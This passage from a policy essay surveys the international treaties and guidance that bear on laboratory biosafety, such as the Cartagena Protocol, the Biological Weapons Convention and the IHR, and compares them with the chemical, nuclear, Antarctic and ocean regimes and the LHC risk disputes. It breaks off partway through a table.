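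Wilson's main criticism was that the treaty applies only after something has gone wrong. He considered the provision for preventive action, but misquoted its threshold as a "significant likelihood" of damage, which a low-probability catastrophe would not meet. The treaty's phrase is "sufficient likelihood", which is vaguer and possibly lower. His conclusion still holds, because the provision concerns damage that will probably follow unless someone responds in time, which describes a leak far better than an experiment that is going to plan.

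His facts on membership are now out of date. When he wrote, only the Czech Republic and Latvia had joined the supplementary treaty, which needed 40 members to take effect. It entered into force on 5 March 2018, and the Biosafety Clearing-House's *Parties to the Cartagena Protocol and its Supplementary Protocol* lists 55 parties to the supplementary treaty and 173 to the Cartagena Protocol. China has joined only the Cartagena Protocol, and the United States, Russia and Canada have joined neither.

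The United States, whose absence Wilson considered a major limitation, still has not joined. It has not joined the Convention on Biological Diversity either, so none of the three treaties would cover a company doing this work in Boston.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans work on biological weapons but not peaceful research. Under Article I, governments promise never to develop, produce or keep biological agents of types or in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". This test depends on purpose, so a company making a virus for vaccine research passes it even if the company's air filters are broken.

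Article III forbids governments to help anyone acquire biological weapons. Wilson considered whether this might restrict the publication of dangerous methods, but noted that Article X protects the exchange of materials and information for peaceful purposes. Article X calls for the "fullest possible exchange" and for governments to carry out the convention without hampering peaceful biological work.

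Article IV, which Wilson did not discuss, extends the ban to private companies by requiring each government to take "any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" the banned activities on its territory. Each government therefore needs a law that lets it stop a company from making a weapon and punish it if it does. Laboratory accidents are not among the banned activities, so the article does not directly require measures against them.

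The convention's members hold a review conference roughly every five years. In 2006 they called on governments to ensure the safety and security of biological agents in laboratories and during transport, to prevent unauthorised access and removal. In 2011 they called for "voluntary management standards on biosafety and biosecurity". Wilson dismissed both calls as non-binding. They may still have some legal weight, because later agreements between a treaty's members can help show what the treaty means. A lawyer could use the 2006 statement to argue that the "necessary measures" in Article IV include locks and access controls. It would be much harder to derive a duty to prevent accidents from standards that governments themselves called voluntary.

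Governments have also agreed to exchange information every year about their laboratories, biodefence research, disease outbreaks and relevant laws. Gronvall and Rozo found in 2015 that the vast majority had consistently failed to do so. The convention's support unit had three staff at the time, and governments agreed in 2022 to add a fourth. The form on laboratories mainly covers the highest-containment facilities, so a BSL-3 laboratory like our company's would usually not appear on it.

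### The inspections that never happened

Governments nearly added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. They began negotiating a protocol to check compliance in 1995, and by spring 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a compromise text of about 200 pages. It would have required governments to declare certain facilities each year, including maximum-containment laboratories. It would also have created an international organisation to visit some of the declared facilities and investigate suspected violations.

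The United States rejected the protocol in July 2001. According to Wilson, it objected that the protocol would not work, would harm biodefence research and would raise costs for the biotechnology industry. The other governments did not continue without the Americans. On the last day of the review conference that December, the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the conference adjourned for a year. The Obama administration later took a similar view of the protocol, arguing that a government could easily hide weapons work behind legitimate research and that advances in biotechnology were making such work harder to monitor.

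The first American objection is a serious one against verifying a laboratory's purpose, because the same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon, and a visitor might not be able to tell which the laboratory intended. It is much easier to check whether a laboratory has working filters and trained staff, but the protocol's visits were meant to test the accuracy of declarations and would not have checked these things. If the protocol had succeeded, our company might have had an occasional visitor, but it would not have had to follow any new safety rules.

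Members tried again in December 2022 by setting up a working group to recommend ways of strengthening the convention, including on compliance and verification. The group aimed to finish by the end of 2025 and has until the next review conference, due no later than 2027. Negotiators came closest to agreeing on new bodies for scientific advice and technical cooperation, and left verification largely for further talks. A session in August 2025 ended without consensus. The convention still has no inspectors. A government that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action.

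Gaps in the convention's membership, at least, are a much smaller problem than they were. Wilson counted 165 members and worried that dangerous work could move to countries outside the convention, but by 2025 it had 189 members.

### Keeping pathogens from terrorists

Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, binds every UN member, including the few that have not joined the weapons convention. It followed the discovery that the Pakistani nuclear scientist A.Q. Khan had passed nuclear technology to North Korea, Iran and Libya. The resolution requires governments to pass and enforce laws that prohibit "any non-State actor" from making, acquiring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

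The resolution also obliges governments to "account for and secure" weapons-related materials in use, storage and transport, and to protect them physically. These materials include items on national control lists, which in many countries include dangerous pathogens. Gronvall and Rozo therefore read the resolution slightly too narrowly when they write that it does not concern legitimate research laboratories. If the company's virus is on such a list, its government should at least require the company to inventory the virus and keep it locked up. This duty covers only biosecurity, so a laboratory could fulfil it completely even if its staff kept getting infected.

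A Security Council committee reviews governments' reports and matches countries that need help with countries that offer it, but it does not inspect laboratories. The Council has extended the committee's mandate to November 2032.

### The health agreements

The International Health Regulations, in force since 2007, require governments to detect disease outbreaks and report those that could spread internationally. They matter to the company mainly after an accident. The regulations define an "event" to include "an occurrence that creates a potential for disease", so a dangerous leak can count before anyone falls ill. Governments must also share information about unusual events "irrespective of origin or source", so laboratory accidents are not exempt. If a technician caught the modified bird flu, the government would have to notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing the case, because a single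 human case of a new influenza subtype is notifiable.

The regulations have much less effect before an accident. Governments must build up certain public health capacities and report on them each year, including whether laboratories have biosafety guidelines, trained staff and a body responsible for inspection. Gronvall and Rozo point out that these requirements mainly concern medical and public health laboratories, which diagnose disease, and do not explicitly cover research or industrial ones. Governments also assess themselves. By 2015, three years after the deadline, more than 80 percent of countries had asked for more time or had not reported. Since 2016, outside experts have been able to evaluate countries, including on biosafety and biosecurity, but only when a country invites them.

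Governments amended the regulations in 2024, adding a higher level of alert called a "pandemic emergency" and a committee to support implementation, but no rules for how laboratories conduct research. The amendments took effect for most countries in September 2025. The United States rejected them and left WHO in January 2026.

The Pandemic Agreement, which WHO's members adopted in May 2025, deals more directly with laboratory safety. Under Article 4, national plans for preventing pandemics should cover the management of biological risks in laboratories, among other matters. Unlike the biodiversity treaties, the agreement is not limited to modified pathogens, so it could apply to accidents like the SARS infections in Beijing. But the obligation is loose. Governments are to strengthen their plans progressively, in line with their own laws and resources, and WHO has no power under the agreement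 to prescribe those laws. The agreement can open for signature only once governments have adopted an annex on sharing pathogen samples and the resulting benefits. It then needs 60 ratifications to enter into force.

None of these instruments imposes a general duty to run a research laboratory safely. The duty of prevention in customary law may partly fill this gap.

### Guidance and voluntary standards

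The treaties lack practical detail, which is found instead in non-binding documents such as the *Laboratory Biosafety Manual*, which WHO has published since 1983. Earlier editions explained the four biosafety levels, safety cabinets, disinfection, packaging and the job of a biosafety officer. The fourth edition, from 2020, sets core requirements for all laboratories and adds stricter measures according to the risk of the particular work, moving away from a fixed level for each organism. Under this approach, our company would assess what the new gene might do and how staff will handle the virus before choosing equipment. This is sensible advice, but it gives a careless laboratory more room to justify weaker precautions, and WHO does not check what laboratories do.

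The World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member governments meet, has passed two resolutions on laboratory safety, both of them only recommendations. The first, in 2005, urged governments to review the safety of their laboratories, train staff and bring public and private laboratories into line with WHO's guidance. It came a year after the last of the SARS laboratory infections. Over the next few years WHO held six workshops for participants from more than 95 countries, but Gronvall and Rozo found little sign of follow-up after that. The resolution had asked for regular progress reports, and ten years later the Assembly's executive board had received none. The second resolution, in 2024, urged governments to strengthen their management of laboratory risks.

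ISO 35001, published in 2019 by the International Organization for Standardization, is a standard for how an organisation manages biological risk. It grew out of a 2008 European agreement that experts from 24 countries helped to write. A laboratory following that agreement plans its precautions, carries them out, checks whether they work and corrects those that don't. It also has a committee to oversee biological risk, keeps an inventory of its pathogens and makes sure that staff are competent. A laboratory can pay an outside auditor to certify that it meets ISO 35001. This makes the standard one of the few instruments here that could bring an independent checker into our company's building, though the company would have to invite the auditor.

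Uptake of the European agreement was modest. In a survey of 114 biosafety professionals in Europe, 63 percent knew of it and 33 percent worked at an institution that had adopted it, although many others used it for reference. The respondents were volunteers who work in biosafety, so adoption across all laboratories was probably lower.

International control can be much tighter, as it is for smallpox. Only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, may keep the live virus. A WHO committee reviews each proposed experiment with it, and WHO teams inspect both sites. Other laboratories that want pieces of the virus's DNA must apply for them, promise not to pass them on without authorisation and report to WHO every year. This system is not based on a treaty. It works largely because vaccination had eradicated the disease and governments had agreed to gather the remaining stocks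 in two places, neither of which is true of influenza.

The table sets out what each instrument would mean for the company. "Binding" means binding on governments.

| Instrument | Binding? | What it requires of the laboratory | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention on Biological Diversity, Article 8(g) | Yes, on its members | Whatever its government chooses, if the organism is modified | Nobody on site; governments report to one another |
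| Cartagena Protocol | Yes, on 173 parties | Controls of the government's choosing; labels on samples sent abroad | A compliance committee, mainly from governments' reports |
| Supplementary Protocol on liability | Yes, on 55 parties | A response if an escape damages biodiversity in another member country | National authorities |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Yes, on its members | No weapons work | No inspectors; governments can complain to the Security Council |
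| Resolution 1540 | Yes, on all UN members | An inventory and physical security, if the pathogen is on a control list | A Security Council committee, from governments' reports |
| International Health Regulations | Yes, on nearly all countries | Nothing directly; the government must report dangerous accidents | Governments themselves, with voluntary outside evaluations |
| Pandemic Agreement | Only after 60 ratifications | Whatever its government includes in a national prevention plan | A conference of its members, from governments' reports |
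| WHO *Laboratory Biosafety Manual* | No | Risk assessment, core precautions and stricter ones where needed | Nobody, unless national law adopts it |
| World Health Assembly resolutions of 2005 and 2024 | No | Nothing directly; they urge governments to act | Nobody independent; WHO reports to the Assembly |
| ISO 35001 | No | A system for managing biological risk | An outside auditor, if the laboratory pays for one |

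## Why was laboratory safety left out, and does other international law cover research?

Governments probably left laboratory safety out of international law without ever deciding to. They wrote treaties about weapons, trade and outbreaks, and laboratory accidents were a side issue in each. The gap has lasted mainly because governments consider laboratories on their territory a domestic matter, and no catastrophe has changed their minds. International law does cover some research in other fields. A treaty limits how much nerve agent a country may make for research, and scientists may not start a project in Antarctica until someone has assessed its effect on the environment.

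### Possible explanations

Most treaties deal with one kind of harm. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) mapped the international rules on dangers from asteroids to pandemics and found them fragmented, with no central body to coordinate them or look out for new dangers. An engineered virus could be a weapon, an environmental hazard and the cause of an outbreak, so each treaty covers part of the problem.

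Old treaties are also hard to apply to problems they were not written for. *Safeguarding the Far Future* (Arvidsson 2023), a doctoral thesis about the Large Hadron Collider dispute, cites the lawyer Silja Voeneky's point that drafters cannot foresee radical new science. Lawyers must also interpret a treaty according to its purpose, which makes it difficult to read a laboratory safety rule, such as a requirement for air filters, into a weapons ban. These difficulties do not explain why governments have failed to agree on a new treaty in the two decades since the SARS laboratory infections.

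Sovereignty better explains why laboratory safety was left out. Most developed countries wanted to limit the Cartagena Protocol to cross-border movement, which would have left each government to regulate work inside its own country. Even for nuclear power, where an accident can contaminate a whole continent, the Convention on Nuclear Safety leaves responsibility for safety with the country that has jurisdiction over the plant.

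Governments and companies also have secrets to protect. The United States gave this as one of its reasons for rejecting inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention. But the proposed inspections concerned weapons, and an inspector who checks ventilation and training records needs to see much less.

Many exemptions reflect the value governments place on free research. For example, the Biological Weapons Convention protects peaceful scientific exchange, and the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI largely exempts research on systems not yet in use.

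Cost better explains why countries fall behind on rules they have already accepted, as most did with the International Health Regulations, than why they oppose new ones. Cost matters most in poorer countries, which may struggle to pay for containment equipment and trained inspectors, but developing countries pushed for the broader version of the Cartagena Protocol. The United States, which could easily afford to comply, never joined.

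Finally, there is no past catastrophe that all governments blame on a laboratory. The obvious candidates are the 1977 influenza and COVID-19, but the origins of both remain in dispute. Arvidsson quotes the American judge Richard Posner, who thought governments would have little difficulty agreeing to stop particle accelerators if they saw a serious danger. Arvidsson also describes Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson's search of the UN's digital library for eight possible threats to human existence. Nuclear war came up most often, there were large gaps on AI and biotechnology, and nothing turned up on physics experiments. Attention seems to follow perceived danger. But Posner was probably too optimistic about how easily governments would then agree to act, because they see pandemics as dangerous and still agreed only to loose duties on laboratories in 2025.

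### Chemicals: limits by weight

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is the hardest case for anyone who thinks secrecy makes inspections impossible. Its Schedule 1 lists chemicals that countries have developed or used as weapons and that have little or no peaceful use, as UK government (2016) guidance explains. Sarin, a nerve agent, is one of them. Countries may still make these chemicals for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, such as testing gas masks. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* limits each country to one tonne of them in total at any time. It also sets limits for individual sites:

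| Site | Permitted purposes | Limit per year | International checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One main "small-scale facility" per country | All four | Within the country's one tonne | Declarations, inspections and monitoring instruments |
| One additional facility for protective work | Protective | 10 kg | The same |
| Other approved facilities | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | 10 kg each | The same |
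| Other laboratories | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | Under 100 g each | None |

A country that plans a new facility in any of the first three rows must describe it to the convention's organisation at least 180 days before work begins. It must then declare every year what the facility made, used and stored, and what it expects to make next. Inspectors check that the declared quantities are correct and, at the smaller facilities, that nobody has diverted the chemicals to another use. Rhodes and Kemp put the organisation's staff at around 500 and its budget at about €70 million a year, while the Biological Weapons Convention has only a handful of staff.

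Secrecy makes inspections harder to negotiate but does not rule them out. Governments accept foreign inspectors in places where their scientists study defences against nerve agents.

However, the system would not transfer easily to biology. Unlike sarin, a trace of virus can multiply and cause an epidemic, so no quantity of a pandemic virus is harmless enough to serve as a threshold. The 100-gram exemption also leaves out many laboratories that do ordinary research. The annex contains little about accidents. Under it, countries must give the highest priority to protecting people and the environment during production, but national law sets the safety standards.

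Lists also become outdated. The *Declarations Handbook* (2022) of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) notes that governments first amended the convention's list of chemicals 22 years after the convention took effect. In 2019, they added three families of chemicals and one individual chemical to Schedule 1.

### Power plants and research reactors

Nuclear safety is the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because the same international agency deals with both commercial and research reactors. Governments adopted a treaty for commercial power plants but only guidance for research reactors.

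The reactor explosion at Chernobyl in 1986 spread radioactive material across Europe. Governments agreed that year on treaties about accident notification and emergency help, and later on the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994). The convention requires each country to license its plants, inspect them and keep the regulator separate from anyone who promotes nuclear energy. But it defines a nuclear installation as a "land-based civil nuclear power plant", so it does not apply to university reactors.

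Even for power plants, the treaty relies on encouragement rather than penalties, and its preamble calls it an "incentive Convention". Governments report on their own progress and discuss one another's reports at meetings held at least every three years. These discussions are confidential, and if governments disagree about what the treaty means, it requires only more consultation.

The IAEA's safety advisers raised concerns about research reactors in 1998 and two years later recommended "an international protocol or a similar legal instrument". A working group then proposed a code of conduct instead, and the agency's board adopted the *Code of Conduct on the Safety of Research Reactors* (2004). It recommends an independent regulator, authorisation at every stage, inspections, training for visiting experimenters, a safety review of significant experiments, and giving neighbouring countries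 enough information to judge the risk for themselves. A code with the same contents for biological research would be a large advance on what exists now. But every provision of the IAEA code is only a recommendation, and the code excludes military reactors.

The more important reason for the difference is probably that the Chernobyl accident happened at a power plant. Another may be that research reactors are often smaller, though the code notes that their power and hazards vary widely. Research reactors were still not a trivial concern. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Advancing Code on Research Reactors* (2004) quoted an agency report that just under half of the world's 272 research reactors still ran on highly enriched uranium, which can also be used in a bomb.

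The code seems to have done some good all the same. Experts from 40 countries concluded at an IAEA meeting that it had improved supervision by regulators. This is weak evidence, because the experts were themselves responsible for applying the code. At the same meeting, a senior IAEA official said that establishing a strong safety culture remained a problem.

### Antarctica and the ocean

The strictest international rules for ordinary science apply in Antarctica. The *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* (1991), in force since 1998, requires research programmes to be assessed for environmental impact before they begin. If a team wants to drill into a lake beneath the ice, its government must decide whether the likely impact is less than "minor or transitory", minor or transitory, or greater, and follow the assessment procedure for that level. If the team later decides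 to drill more holes, that change must be assessed too.

Observers from other governments may inspect every part of a research station and its records, and their reports become public. If two governments disagree about an assessment and have not agreed on how to resolve the dispute within 12 months, either can take it to arbitration or, if both have accepted the court's jurisdiction, to the International Court of Justice. None of the biological treaties gives outsiders comparable access to a laboratory. The weak point is that Article 8, which contains the duty to assess, only requires governments to use the assessment in planning and does not forbid projects with a large impact.

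The same protocol requires governments to give scientific research priority in Antarctica and exempts research from its ban on mining. Governments therefore value research there and still regulate it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they leave research alone because they value it.

Ocean fertilisation is the other case in which governments wrote rules specifically for experiments. Scientists add iron or other nutrients to seawater so that plankton bloom and absorb carbon dioxide, which might slow climate change but might also disrupt food webs or cause harmful algal blooms. According to the International Maritime Organization's page *Marine geoengineering*, the members of two treaties against dumping waste at sea, the London Convention and the London Protocol, agreed in 2008 to allow only "legitimate scientific research". In 2010 they adopted a framework for deciding which projects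 qualify, which includes an environmental assessment. Scientists therefore have to justify an ocean fertilisation experiment in advance, whereas the Biological Weapons Convention requires only that an experiment to alter a virus have a peaceful purpose.

In 2013 the London Protocol's members adopted an amendment to make the controls on ocean fertilisation legally binding. It would require a national permit for each research project and allow members to add other techniques later. It is still not in force because two-thirds of the protocol's 55 members, or 37, must accept it. Only nine had done so by November 2025, according to IEAGHG's *London Convention and London Protocol Annual Meeting LC47/LP20 meeting 2025* (2025). That was three more than a year earlier, and at that rate reaching 37 would take more than nine further years.

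The 2008 and 2010 decisions apply in the meantime, and in 2025 members drew up a plan to win more acceptances. The delay matters because companies have become interested. IEAGHG reports concern about projects that are meant to earn money from carbon credits and may not have permits or share their science.

### What made binding rules possible?

Governments have accepted binding rules on research mainly where the work takes place outside undisputed national territory, or where they wanted to stop a weapon. Antarctica, for example, has no agreed owner. Much of the ocean belongs to no country, but even there most governments have been slow to turn guidance into law. Nuclear reactors are on national territory, and governments accepted a binding treaty on them only after a disaster. That treaty covers only power plants and has little enforcement.

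Chemical weapons were different because they had already killed on a large scale, the worst chemicals had almost no commercial use, and inspectors could check a tank's contents against what had been declared. Earlier rules also helped, since the Antarctic protocol relies on inspection rights from a 1959 treaty and the ocean rules grew out of existing controls on dumping.

A laboratory that alters bird flu has few of these advantages. It is on national territory, its work may lead to a vaccine, and inspectors cannot measure the danger. The comparisons therefore suggest that sovereignty and the lack of agreement on a catastrophe to prevent explain the gap better than secrecy or respect for free research. The four fields differ in too many ways to settle the question, but they show that regulating research internationally is possible.

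### The duty of prevention

Customary international law already requires every country to take reasonable care to prevent significant harm abroad, including harm from dangerous laboratories. This duty binds even countries that have not joined the biodiversity treaties, such as the United States.

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, gives the fullest account of the duty in *Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001), a set of draft articles with commentary. The document traces the duty to the Trail Smelter case, a dispute over fumes that drifted from a Canadian smelter into the United States, and notes that the International Court of Justice confirmed it in 1996.

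The articles cover lawful activities that risk significant harm abroad "through their physical consequences". They include activities with "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm", and the country at risk need not border the one where the activity takes place. An experiment to help bird flu spread between mammals fits this description well. The commission considered listing hazardous activities but decided against it, because new technology would soon make the list out of date and because the danger depends on how people carry out the work. The duty therefore has an advantage over the Cartagena Protocol, which covers only modified organisms, and over the chemical convention, whose schedules change slowly.

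To take reasonable care over the bird flu company in the previous section, its government would at least need to know about the experiment. It should probably also assess the risk, set containment conditions, inspect the laboratory and warn other countries if the danger is serious. The final articles kept an early draft's requirement that governments authorise such activities before they begin. A government that let anyone alter pandemic viruses without permission would struggle to argue that it had taken reasonable care, even if nothing had escaped. But the duty concerns a government's conduct, not the outcome, so a government with good rules and regular inspections could fulfil it and still have an accident.

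The general duty is binding, but the detailed articles are not a treaty. Pemmaraju, who led the International Law Commission's work on them, records in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2023) that the UN General Assembly only "took note" of the text. A page the commission last updated in 2015 lists no treaty based on it. Negotiators on biological safety knew of the articles, because the secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity sent them in 2006 to the group discussing liability for modified organisms. But the resulting treaty deals mainly with what happens after an accident.

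### Why is the duty hard to enforce before an accident?

Suppose a neighbouring country hears about the company's experiment and wants to stop it. It needs evidence that the host government has been careless, but the host controls access to the laboratory. Governments have not agreed on a containment standard for judging the laboratory's precautions. The host can also find a respectable scientist to testify that the risk is negligible, because published estimates for this kind of work differ widely.

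Under the articles, the neighbour can insist on being consulted about managing the risk, but it cannot veto the experiment. The experiment is not unlawful merely because the host has neglected its duty. If talks fail, the articles allow either side to call for an impartial fact-finding commission, but a host that has never agreed to the articles can refuse. The International Court of Justice can decide such a case only if both governments have accepted its authority.

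The attempts to stop the Large Hadron Collider show how courts handle an unlikely scientific danger. Wilson reports that the European Court of Human Rights rejected a request for an emergency order in a brief email that gave no reasons. A federal court in Hawaii held that the argument belonged in the political process. Arvidsson points out that only a small community of experts could follow the science, so judges depended on the people whose work they were supposed to review. The courts did no harm by staying out, because the collider's critics were almost certainly wrong about the danger, but a court would face the same difficulty with a pathogen experiment that really was dangerous.

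A case brought after harm had occurred would also be difficult. The injured country would have to prove where the virus came from, and the host government might conceal the accident, as the Soviet government did after Sverdlovsk.

More specific rules would help courts. Arvidsson cites the legal scholar Eric Johnson, who imagined an international safety agency with binding standards for particle accelerators. Johnson argued that if the collider's operators had broken one of these standards, a court could have ordered them to stop for a time without working out whether the machine might create a black hole. Similarly, it is much easier for a court to establish that a laboratory has no permit, or that nobody has tested its air filters, than to decide whether a government has taken reasonable care.

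## Should the law govern what scientists do, and not only what they produce?

The law should govern some of what scientists do, because a few kinds of experiment could harm people far outside the laboratory before anyone has a product to regulate. The case is stronger for rules on how scientists carry out dangerous work than for rules on what they may study. It has five premises:

1. Some research does harm before any product exists.
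2. The harm can fall on people who never agreed to the risk.
3. It may be irreversible, so compensation comes too late.
4. Researchers who judge the risks of their own work have a conflict of interest.
5. Rules tied to funding or products miss part of the work.

### Harm, consent and compensation

The SARS infections in Beijing in 2004 show that research can kill people even when it yields no product, since a student's mother died. Workplace safety law already covers laboratories, but it exists mainly to protect staff, and she was not on the staff. Experiments are also less predictable than most industrial work. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, points out that engineers dislike surprises while experimenters hope for them. So even if laboratory outbreaks are usually small, a good safety record with familiar viruses is weak evidence about a new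 one.

The people at risk include foreigners and future generations, who have no say in the matter. *The Ethics of Global Catastrophic Risk from Dual-Use Bioengineering* (Baum and Wilson, 2013) argues that their welfare counts as much as anyone else's. One of its arguments is that people would choose fair rules if they did not know which member of society they would be.

Still, people impose small risks on strangers all the time, by driving for instance, and the strangers may benefit from the research. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court similarly held in 2010, in a case about the Large Hadron Collider, that all citizens of a society built on science and technology must bear the uncertainties that lie beyond present knowledge. But it required public authorities to gather the available evidence first and have experts assess the risk. Drivers must also meet conditions, such as having a licence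 and insurance. Nobody can ask eight billion people for their consent, so a decision by a public authority is the nearest substitute, though a poor one for foreigners, whom the authority does not represent.

Liability, the duty to pay for damage, can prevent harm as well as compensate for it. Fear of lawsuits may be one reason why firms followed the 1976 US guidelines on genetic engineering, which did not bind them. But liability deters a laboratory only if it expects investigators to trace the accident and can afford to pay. This makes liability a reasonable deterrent to small accidents but a poor one to pandemics. A laboratory with assets of $100 million can lose no more than that, whether an accident kills a thousand people or ten million. The victims would also have to prove where the virus came from, which nobody has managed for the 1977 influenza.

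A court can also order someone to stop before any harm is done. Johnson cites a 1946 American case about coal mining that threatened to undermine a railway. The judges said that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". If courts took that attitude to experiments, there might be less need for regulation, but the failed attempts to stop the Large Hadron Collider suggest that they won't.

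### Who judged the risk of the collider?

Critics feared that smashing protons together could create a tiny black hole that would grow until it swallowed the Earth. Physicists' argument that this was safe changed several times. According to Johnson, physicists gave an assurance in 1999 that no collider in the foreseeable future could make black holes. In 2001, two teams of theorists showed that the Large Hadron Collider might make them. In 2003, a group at CERN concluded that any black holes would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, which physicists have predicted but not confirmed. A year later, a pioneer of the theory cast doubt on whether this radiation exists. CERN then commissioned a further analysis, published in 2008, which also considered what would happen if black holes did not evaporate.

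The analysts were not independent. All five members of the group that wrote CERN's 2008 safety report worked in its theory division. One of them, Michelangelo Mangano, also co-wrote the analysis on which the report relied. His co-author, Steven Giddings, worked elsewhere but had arranged a visiting position at CERN. Their paper found "no risk of any significance whatsoever". The safety group restated this as "no conceivable danger", and another CERN committee called the report "proof". John Ellis, a CERN theorist who worked on the safety reviews, later described them as a "foregone conclusion".

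It is hard to see who else could have done the work. By CERN's own account, half the world's particle physicists do research there, and many of the others know them. CERN's physicists also had every reason not to destroy the Earth, but wanting to survive does not stop people from overlooking their own mistakes. In 2007 a magnet unit for the collider blew apart during a test because its designers had missed what the director of the laboratory that built it called "some very simple balance of forces". Nobody had caught the mistake in four engineering reviews.

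American judges never ruled on whether CERN's Large Hadron Collider was dangerous. In *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that "speculative fear of future harm" did not entitle anyone to sue. It added that the US government was only an observer at CERN, so a ruling against the government would not stop the collider.

The German claimant could not sue CERN, which is immune from lawsuits in its member states over its official work, so she wanted her government to press it for lower collision energies. The Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG) accepted that the greater the possible harm, the lower the probability at which the state must act. It also held that current scientific knowledge must practically rule out an apocalyptic result. But it left the government to weigh scientific opinion, because judges cannot settle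 a scientific controversy, and it found that the claimant had not made a coherent case. A court in North Rhine-Westphalia later did address the danger and, according to Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says*, relied on CERN's own safety reports.

Johnson thinks judges don't need to learn particle physics to do better. They could ask who assessed the risk and what those people had at stake. They could also be more suspicious of a long, complicated argument than of a simple one, because bias can enter it at more points.

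### What if the safety argument is wrong?

Even honest, independent experts make mistakes, and this matters most when the risk they calculate is tiny, as Fouchier's was. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a calculation gives the chance of disaster only on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. The full risk is the sum of two parts:

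- the chance that the argument is sound, times the chance of disaster if it is sound
- the chance that the argument is flawed, times the chance of disaster if it is flawed

Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report is seriously flawed and, if it is, a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster. The possibility of a flaw alone then creates a risk of one in a million, a thousand times the report's estimate. With 6.5 billion people at stake, roughly the world's population at the time, the expected death toll rises from about 6.5 to about 6,500.

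A one-in-a-thousand chance that a safety argument is flawed is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. An earlier American collider ran for five years before two researchers noticed a gap in its safety argument, though their corrected analysis still put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

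Ord and colleagues concede that the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed is much harder to estimate. If that chance is also one in a billion, the total risk hardly changes. Such a low figure is defensible for the collider, because nobody has seen a particle collision cause a disaster, but not for a laboratory that alters bird flu, because laboratory workers have caught viruses and passed them on. Ord and colleagues' argument therefore applies more strongly to pathogens than to the collider.

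No catastrophe followed, and the physicists were almost certainly right that none would. People with an interest in the collider assessed its risk, and the courts did not independently check their work. But this does not show that the collider was dangerous, as Johnson acknowledges, or that outsiders would have reached a better answer. Some of the figures that critics quote are unreliable. Wilson reported that Ord put the risk of disaster between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, but Ord and colleagues described their numbers as purely illustrative. Wilson also reported that the astronomer Martin Rees put the risk at about 1 in 50 million, but according to Ellis, Rees said he had never made an estimate.

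The case supports the modest reform of having someone without a stake check the assessment. Ord and colleagues suggest that one team assess the risk while another tries to show that the danger is real.

### What do narrower rules miss?

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from a commercial supplier. *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015) reports that no law prohibited him from acquiring them. He had used a false letterhead to pass off his home as a laboratory, and pleaded guilty to wire fraud. Funding conditions and product rules could not have stopped him, because he had no grant and was not selling anything.

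Congress responded with a law on transfers of dangerous pathogens. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the FBI asked for a list of laboratories that held anthrax bacteria. The list was probably incomplete, because laboratories that had neither sent nor received the bacteria since April 1997 did not have to register.

Congress closed this gap in 2001 and 2002 by regulating who may possess and use the pathogens. That is direct regulation of research, so the example gives little support to a defender of narrow rules, who could say that legislators can close each gap as they find it. Other gaps remain. According to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, the US rules cover the genetic material of a listed virus only as a whole genome, so they leave out shorter sequences that might be dangerous.

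### Freedom of inquiry

Freedom of research matters because nobody can know in advance which questions will prove useful, and because officials may be tempted to block work that embarrasses them. Article 5 of Germany's constitution protects this freedom. In the collider case, the Federal Constitutional Court warned against expanding safety requirements at the expense of free research. The court reasoned that large physics experiments would be impossible if the state had to disprove every theoretical warning.

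But the German constitution also protects life. The court held that where scientists cannot rule out a plausible route to catastrophe, public authorities must take suitable precautions. Freedom of research in Germany therefore limits regulation but does not exempt scientists from it. The US Constitution does not mention research. The First Amendment protects much of what scientists publish, but how far it protects their experiments is unsettled.

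The objection is much stronger against some rules than others. Scientists who have to test their air filters can still study any question they like, but a ban on making a virus more transmissible limits what they can study, because there may be no other way to learn what the experiment would reveal. Bans therefore need a stronger justification and should be rare.

### What does regulation cost research?

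Baum and Wilson note that genetic engineering has produced insulin for people with diabetes and vaccines against hepatitis B and HPV. Rules that delay similar products can also lead to deaths, which are harder to see than deaths from an accident. The microbiologists Arturo Casadevall and David Relman warned that the US rules on listed pathogens, known as select agents, might hinder work on vaccines and treatments and so leave society more vulnerable.

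The most direct evidence comes from a 2010 study by Dias and colleagues, a team led by Elizabeth Casman at Carnegie Mellon University. They compared research papers on anthrax and Ebola from before and after the laws of 2001 and 2002, using *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules did not cover, as a control. They counted papers, authors and collaborations, leaving out reviews and other papers that the rules would not affect, and compared output with research funding. They also interviewed researchers by phone. Morse reports the main results, and the last column of the table is derived from them.

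| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
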